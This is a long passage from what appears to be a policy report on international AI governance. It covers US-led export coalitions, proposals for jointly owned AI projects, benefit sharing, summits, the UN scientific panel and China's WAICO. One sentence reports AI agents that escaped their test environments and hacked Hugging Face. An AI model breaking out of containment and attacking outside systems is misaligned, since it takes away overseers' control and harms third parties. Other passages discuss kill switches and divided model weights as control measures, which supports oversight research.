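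A country might build a weaker AI system of its own because an ally could cut off access to a better one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American model brings the country 10 units of benefit a year and a home-built one 7. If a sudden cut-off would do 20 units of harm, because hospitals and tax offices had come to rely on the American model, that model is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below 15% a year. A written guarantee could lower that chance. So could permission to keep a copy of the model, but the American government would then lose control over how others used it.

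Other American policies have added to the doubts. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* describes a February 2026 hearing that exposed the tension between courting allies and threatening them with tariffs and claims on their territory. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June, but the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", alongside plans to strengthen its chip industry.

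The United States and chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea depend on each other, so Washington has a reason to treat them well. Costa Rica and Kazakhstan have much less leverage. Hosting facilities can also provoke public opposition. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

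The June cut-off also shows how a safety measure can damage an alliance. According to Krishnan, American officials were worried about how people might use the models and wanted to review them before release. Allies share that worry, but they had no part in the decision. The United States and its allies could have agreed on a procedure in which allied institutes tested a model before release and governments gave notice of any restriction. That might have met the security concern without making every foreign customer wonder whether it would be next, but the United States would have had to trust allies with early access to its most capable models.

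### Do commercial aims crowd out safety?

At the June summit, Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and should see it as an opportunity. Pax Silica has since taken that approach, with projects on cargo, training for manufacturing workers and industrial zones. A coalition built to sell American technology may be reluctant to adopt rules that delay sales, and partners who want chips have little reason to press for such rules.

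Commercial benefits may hold together a coalition that safety rules alone could not. Customs officers who learn to trace chips for trade reasons gain a skill that an agreement on compute would also require. Governments that already meet every few months could add incident reports or testing standards to their agenda with little extra work. O'Keefe's design depends on countries accepting rules partly to get the technology.

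Once members have received the chips and models, the coalition has less to offer in return for new safety promises. Governments that intend to add safety requirements would do better to attach them to the next round of exports than to wait until the data centres are running.

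## Could countries build advanced AI jointly or share its benefits?

A country that rents a foreign AI model can lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. The country would be safer if it owned part of the project that built the model. Several researchers have designed AI projects that countries would own together. Others think the leading country should build advanced AI itself and share the benefits, so that other countries have less reason to race.

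### Three designs for a joint project

The least demanding design is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes one version, a mainly European institution for research on trustworthy AI.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further. It proposes a treaty that would allow only one consortium in the world to train advanced AI.

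Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) falls between the two. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that built the first global satellite network.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who belongs** | EU and associated countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | Any country that signs, ideally including the US and China | The US and eight allies as founders; other countries and large companies can buy in |
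| **Who pays** | Mainly public money, about €35 billion over three years | Member states | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| **Who controls the model** | Member governments, with expert boards advising them | The consortium | Governments that hold shares; the US has 52% of the votes |
| **Who may use it** | Members, with limits on sensitive technology | All members, once results pass safety checks | Members; other countries get restricted access if they stop frontier training |
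| **What members give up** | Money; outside work continues | All advanced AI development outside the consortium | Frontier training outside the project |

Members of MAGIC, the proposed consortium, would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Later they would track AI chips and deny them to countries that stayed out. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and would build stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. Meta reports using about 38 times that limit to train its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so a treaty setting it would come too late for many existing models. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how to persuade governments to sign.

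### Why CERN could be open

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. Many of Europe's physicists had left for the United States, and particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one European country. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council.

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These rules helped CERN work with Soviet physicists from the late 1960s, although it let its agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

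AI researchers could not safely copy CERN's openness. Particle physics produces little that a country needs to hide from its rivals, but a frontier model can find weaknesses in a power company's software, and anyone who copies the model's weights gains that ability. A CERN for AI that published everything would make its most dangerous work available to everyone. If it kept secrets, its members would have to decide whom to trust with them, a decision CERN's founders largely avoided.

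CERN also had no rich private competitors. CFG wants to spend about €12 billion a year on a CERN for AI, roughly a fiftieth of what America's biggest technology companies are expected to spend on compute clusters in 2026. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the institution would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

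European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has promised to propose a research council that would pool Europe's resources, much as CERN does. But in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue that the EU's current initiatives fall short of a real CERN for AI. They want a publicly governed centre with its own treaty.

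### How Intelsat divided control

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that a satellite network is a useful comparison because AGI, like satellites, will probably have mainly commercial uses. In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. AT&T, the telephone company, planned a network that would have served mainly rich countries. The American government wanted one that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

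In 1962 the U.S. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to work with other countries on a global communications satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to its inventions and technical data. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60% at the start. The agreements limited all later members to a combined 17%, so the American share could never fall below half.

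The United States still needed some allied support for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required its votes plus another 12.5% of the total. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so with their help the United States could then overcome European opposition.

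The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreements promised a renegotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat.

The same bargain would be riskier for America's partners in an AI project. If AI speeds up AI research, the American lead could grow during the interim period, and the United States would then need its partners less when the bargain was renegotiated.

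Intelsat is also weak evidence that rivals can build something together. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own small system in 1971. The United States had kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, partly because it feared Soviet delays. Even allied members, though they shared a commercial network, set up separate, classified satellites for their armed forces. Civilian and military AI are much harder to separate. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this complicates a joint AI project and suggest giving full access only to a few close allies.

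### Who would control an Intelsat for AGI?

The founders in MacAskill's draft are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply the chip industry. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

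Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights or changing the goals developers train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

This protection may have a gap, because companies could buy shares but only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the shares that countries held, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The only check left would be that six of the nine founders must agree.

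Voting rules are little use if one member can take the model. Forethought's draft therefore proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock the model. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These safeguards would have to work even against a government with half of the data centres on its territory. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

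### Sharing benefits without sharing the project

Countries could also share the benefits of AI without building it together. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways to do this: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Compute and technical help give the recipient the most independence, but the recipient could use them to build dangerous systems. Providers keep more control when they share only access to a finished model, which also means they can withdraw that access. Access can also be less useful where people lack a reliable internet connection, as about a third of the world's people do, or where it is expensive relative to income. At prices from around the start of 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model cost $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and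 17% in Ethiopia.

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but companies and governments have a poor record of giving it away. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a limit on its investors' returns and a plan to send the excess to a non-profit, but later dropped the limit to attract investment. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

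*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. The United States could give China new medicines, or access to a model one to three generations old, without much affecting the balance of power between them, but giving China a say over the newest American model would affect it a great deal. China would probably want that kind of power before it gave up its own frontier programme, since the United States could later withdraw ordinary benefits. Washington, worried about relative gains, would therefore be least willing to make the offer most likely to satisfy China.

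### When would a state accept second place?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of getting all of it. This is plausible for wealth, because a fifth of an enormous fortune would meet most of a country's needs.

Suppose a state has a 20% chance of winning the race and values any share of the benefits at the square root of that share. Having everything is worth 1, so racing is worth 0.20, while a 20% share is worth about 0.45 if the leader delivers it. The state should then accept the share if it thinks the leader is at least 45% likely to keep its promise.

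Many governments would worry more about being at a rival's mercy. Suppose that outcome is worth −10 to the state on the same scale, whether it lost the race or the leader broke its promise. Racing is now worth (0.20 × 1) − (0.80 × 10), or −7.8, and the state should accept the share if the leader has more than about a 21% chance of keeping its promise. If the state is evenly matched with its rival, that threshold rises to about 53%, and offering the state half of everything instead of a fifth lowers it only to about 51%.

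A state that mainly fears domination should therefore accept second place if the leader is more likely to keep its promises than the state is to win the race. The size of the state's share of the benefits hardly matters. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might still refuse.

The leader also needs a reason to offer a deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a treaty could benefit even a country with an 80% chance of winning, if it thinks the danger of catastrophe is high enough and does not value victory too much. The weaker side could also offer concessions, as the Europeans did when they accepted a minority of Intelsat's votes.

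### Would the winner keep its promise?

While either side might still lose the race, both have reason to promise the other a share of the benefits, but once one side has won, it no longer needs the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a closely related promise, that the United States will never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and identifies two problems that also apply to a promise to share benefits.

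Two problems make it hard to trust a country's promises about advanced AI. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Even a government that had deposited a trillion dollars with a neutral party could decide that breaking its promise was worth losing the money. The second is the type shift problem, in which a country's aims change. A rival might trust the current American president but not the next one, or might expect any president to become more aggressive after gaining so much power.

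*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends treaties, deposits and small reversible steps. For instance, China might halt part of its AI programme but keep the staff and data centres, so it could restart if the United States cheated. The threat of restarting works only while China can still catch up.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very hard or impossible for the leader to break its promise. MacAskill's divided weights and kill switches have a similar purpose. A simpler method would be to give the weaker country something it could keep, such as chips on its own soil or a copy of the model. The transfers that make a promise most believable are often the most dangerous, because the recipient could use them to resume the race and might guard them badly.

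Patell and Guest argue that the promise might reassure a rival even if it is only fairly credible and lasts only until the balance changes, provided the rival doubts that AI can bring dominance at all or expects to catch up within a few years.

### What middle powers can do together

Middle powers would gain a great deal from a promised share of AI's benefits, but they have no frontier programme to give up in return, so they need some other way to influence the leading country. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will be able to ration access to the best models. It did so briefly in June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic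 gave institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its Mythos model.

Control of part of the supply chain would help in almost all of their scenarios. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to threaten to withhold their chipmaking machines, materials and memory. Washington could retaliate by restricting access to processors, and American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Relying on the mutual dependence described earlier is safer.

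*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more ambitious, arguing that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling compute, data and researchers. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes emigrants who might not want to return. The paper acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

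Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that building advanced AI jointly would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's write-up of an interview with him. The annual cost would be less than a fifth of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on compute clusters. Leicht's earlier *Import Imperatives* instead recommended making less advanced models at home and buying access to the best ones from several suppliers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise urged middle powers to compete in using AI well.

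So far, governments have mostly started smaller or national projects:

- Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it will still depend on the United States.
- In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money.
- The International Computing and AI Network pools compute, data and talent from several countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
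- Britain plans to work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Joint purchasing would cost much less than building a frontier model. Brookings proposes that middle powers commit to buying from one another's companies for hospitals, power grids and railways, where control and reliability can matter more than price. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that an alternative to American and Chinese systems is viable only if middle powers agree on purchasing standards and combine their buying power.

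Countries could also use their combined purchasing power to demand safety. If one country refused to let its banks and hospitals use a model without independent tests and incident reports, the developer might give up that market. It would be more likely to comply if Europe, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada all made the same demand. Their testing institutes could write the conditions, and nobody would have to build another frontier model.

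The United States might object even to this. The State Department's draft letter about choosing between coalitions, described earlier, warned against "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter did not name China, so Brookings thinks the warning could also apply to independent projects by middle powers. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes another option, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access.

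### Would a joint project be safer?

A project with exclusive rights to advanced AI would have no competitor to restrain it if its leaders abused their power. MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single government, because each member would insist on checks against the others. But he still lists concentration of power among his main doubts, and thinks well-regulated private companies might be better at preventing it.

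He also worries about bureaucracy, because a project that needs several governments to agree may fall behind its competitors or handle an emergency badly. If six of nine founders must approve a release, though, the delay gives testers more time. The same rule would be dangerous for a shutdown, so a sensible treaty would make it much easier to stop a system than to release it.

More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the model. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide researchers into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy could slow safety research and that it conflicts with open membership. They suggest that many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most sensitive work. Most members would then have to trust the laboratory without being able to see that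 work.

A joint project might also make the race worse by adding another competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories that each gain by finishing first but bear only part of the danger they create. In the main example, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they would take 69 months. Adding laboratories gives each one more reason to hurry and raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculates. If the laboratories immediately shared every discovery, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

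These numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which the laboratories are identical companies. A middle-power project a year behind the frontier would put less pressure on the leaders than an equal competitor would. But the model still gives a reason to ask whether a joint project would replace existing competitors or add to their number.

A CERN for AI would join the race if it tried to build frontier models, though it could avoid this by concentrating on safety research. An Intelsat for AGI would merge the efforts of the United States and its allies, but China would probably remain outside at first. MacAskill wants its training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project has a big enough lead to pause when necessary. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. China would see its rivals speeding up and would have to trust them to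 pause as promised. MAGIC would slow the race most, but only if the United States and China had already agreed to stop competing.

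## What have summits and worldwide institutions achieved?

Since 2023, governments have tried to bring nearly all countries together, first at a series of AI summits and later at the United Nations. These efforts have so far produced voluntary promises, several testing institutes and two international scientific assessments. No summit or UN body has set a binding limit on what a developer may build.

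### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together | Government testing institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; separately, 16 companies | Companies would publish safety frameworks | Most leading American developers did so; several other companies missed the deadline |
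| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Large investment announcements |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings | More investment pledges |

Britain organised the first summit around the dangers of frontier AI and invited China despite objections at home. In the Bletchley Declaration, the American and Chinese governments both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but no government promised specific action. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States set up institutes for this purpose, and these later helped form the network described above.

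The most specific promises at the Seoul summit came from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would name the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks low enough. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would stop, because it sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

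France used the third summit to attract investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in the country. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

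India, the first host from the Global South, wanted to spread AI's benefits more widely. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift away from theoretical hazards. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. Companies might have built some of this infrastructure without a summit.

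More parties signed the summit's declaration after the meeting closed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the Indian government's first count of 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said on the last scheduled day of the meeting that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but he could accept the declaration because its principles are voluntary.

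Three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but they promised less about safety. This is partly because there were more signatories, but also because the Trump administration took office between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the French and Indian hosts wanted investment more than restrictions.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, will be responsible for carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for innovation and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly. Switzerland has not yet said what it will ask governments or companies to promise.

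### Two scientific assessments

After the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews what researchers know about general-purpose AI, the harm it might do and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, and a panel nominated by some 30 governments advised them.

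The report seems to have influenced lawmakers in both of the leading AI countries. Tanner and colleagues write that participants at a private meeting in July 2026 said the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. The remarks about China are anonymous, and two governments can use the same categories while regulating very differently. Even so, common categories could help rivals. Disagreement about the size of the danger can prevent them from agreeing on a pause, and a shared assessment might narrow that disagreement without requiring either side to reveal secrets.

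The UN now has its own assessment. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, only four months after it first met. The report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety as well as the science of AI.

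According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, agents could handle tasks three to eight times as large by the next annual report. The panel therefore needs to publish more often, and has begun to. In September it issued a brief on OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

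The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs thought that these would politicise the evidence, so others must decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that clear evidence may come only when it is "too late to act on it".

The panel also has to satisfy both scientists and governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), former UN negotiator Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in talks on AI, argues that scientific bodies lose authority if they neglect either political legitimacy or scientific independence. The UN panel has members from more of the world than earlier assessments did. But its findings are not fully independent confirmation of the *International AI Safety Report*, since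 Bengio has led both the panel and the report.

### The first Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel. The panel presents its findings at each session, and governments, companies and other groups discuss what to do. All 193 UN members could take part in the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

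The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Prioritising capacity-building makes sense for a government with few data centres and no AI developers to regulate, but it means that including more governments in a discussion may not increase the pressure for safety.

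Human rights also divided the participants. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI rules to rest on international human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements from Japan, Turkey, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Agreement looked most likely on universal access to the technology. Few statements suggested where governments should deal with AI's dangers to peace and security.

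The session's main product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. It notes areas of emerging agreement, such as the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, but does not commit governments to anything. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York, so its future may depend on what governments agree there.

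### The G7 reporting framework

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can publish answers to a standard set of questions about how they find and reduce risks, through a framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Outsiders can use these answers to compare companies, though each company writes its own.

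G7 officials updated the framework in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and their most detailed promises on AI concerned children's safety. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

### China's proposals

China has made a series of proposals since Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The longest is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point document that Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. It calls for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, help for developing countries, safety testing and the sharing of information about threats. It treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The plan recommends actions for countries to take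 but includes no deadlines or inspections.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, with the stated aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founding members, which include no Western country.

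Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, which would average about seven places a year for each of the 134 countries in the developing bloc. Participants in the July meeting said WAICO was for show and had no clear commitments, and thought that China had helped developing countries more by releasing open models. As of early December 2026, it is unclear how many signatories have ratified the agreement, or whether the organisation has begun any work.

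The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for this approach more fully. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme that produced the paper. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the organisation's staff, but the wider list of contributors includes employees of Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, and academics from Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil.

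The paper argues that AI risks cross borders, so no country can contain them alone or escape them. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so greater press attention probably explains some of the increase. The paper says export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. It recommends a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities and equal opportunities for all countries to develop and use AI.

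The argument about shared risk is sound, but it does not settle the debate over export controls, because a country could report accidents to the UN and still refuse to sell advanced chips to a rival. WAICO also fits awkwardly with a UN-centred system, because China set it up outside the UN. However, its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

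### Why the United States objects

The United States has consistently opposed worldwide AI rules since 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States criticised the Global Dialogue at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it were "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States sent only a working-level official to speak at the Dialogue's first session in July.

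The disagreement reached the Security Council again on 23 September 2026, when France organised the council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

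President Trump repeated the objection on 19 November at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, has "globalist regulation" instead of "robust regulation". The IANS wording would rule out strict domestic rules as well as international ones, while Anadolu's is closer to what Kratsios had been saying all year.

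Trump's main reason for objecting was that regulation would hold back innovation. He also said he was proud that the United States led the world in AI, and a leading country has an obvious interest in avoiding rules written by countries behind it. On the same visit, however, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted minimum guardrails, and the two governments had already agreed to set up an incident channel. He therefore seems to object to worldwide regulators rather than to every agreement with a rival.

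The American reasons also apply more strongly to some institutions than to others. A worldwide agency that had to license every new model could cause long delays, but a scientific report or a common definition of an AI incident seems less likely to hold back innovation.

### Is it worth including everyone?

The best argument for broad membership is that AI affects countries that have no part in building it. More than one participant in the Brookings discussion saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. A country that helped write a rule may be more willing to enforce it, for example by refusing to host a data centre for a developer trying to escape restrictions elsewhere.

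The drawback of including more governments is that each may object to something. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a demanding text. The chance that all of them accept it is about 60% with ten governments, 23% with 29, and one in 20,000 with 193. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show why negotiators tend to remove anything controversial.

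The General Assembly could avoid this by voting, since it does not need unanimity. But its resolutions are generally not binding, and a majority without the United States and China would exclude about 90% of the computing power in the panel's figures. A limit on frontier training would first need the agreement of those two governments and of the few countries that supply their chips.

Other tasks need many more participants. Criminals can run an open-weight model from almost anywhere, so a system for reporting attacks is more useful if it covers most of the world. Scientific assessments also benefit from broad membership, because people in other countries can notice harms that American and Chinese researchers miss. These tasks require governments to share information, which is easier to accept than a limit on what their companies may build.

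### Many forums, few obligations

Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials could attend the G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the Global Dialogue, two other UN technology meetings in Geneva and the Shanghai conference. A large government can send a different team to each, while a small one may have only two or three people to cover them all.

The forums could still divide the work sensibly, with the UN panel supplying evidence, the testing institutes developing methods, and summits putting pressure on companies. One participant in the Brookings discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new ones. There are already some signs of coordination, as the same categories of risk have spread from one scientific report into the laws of rival countries.

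Countries can also choose the forums with the fewest obligations. The United States rejected the Paris statement, endorsed the one in New Delhi and then won support from 34 other countries for its own pro-growth statement in June. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and WAICO in July. Joining both was easy because neither requires much of its members, and it was probably sensible for a country that wants technology from both superpowers.

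Governments' choice of the easiest forum has done little damage so far, because none of the forums is demanding. The danger would be greater if one became stricter. For instance, if the Geneva summit asked developers to accept outside testing before release, a reluctant government could cite its membership of another body as proof that it was already cooperating.

Common definitions would make this excuse less convincing. The G7 is encouraging companies to adopt an existing OECD classification of AI incidents, and New York and California have coordinated their own definitions. If the UN, WAICO and the US-China channel all used compatible terms, a government could send the same accident report to all three. Outsiders could then compare what countries had disclosed, even if those countries reported to different forums.

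## Does keeping a technological lead help or hinder safety agreements?

The United States enforced strict rules on which chips China could buy, while governments promised each other very little at summits. American officials defend these rules as a way to stay ahead in AI, but people disagree about whether a lead makes a safety agreement more or less likely.

Those who favour keeping the lead argue that it gives a country time and bargaining power. A country seven months ahead can spend some of those months testing a dangerous model and still be first. It can also offer its rival chips or market access in return for safety commitments. Opponents reply that the lagging country responds to this pressure by working faster, hiding its capabilities, and suspecting that any proposal to slow down is a trick to keep it behind. In the model of leaders and laggards described earlier, a wide gap made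 the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, so both sides may be partly right.

### American chip rules in December 2026

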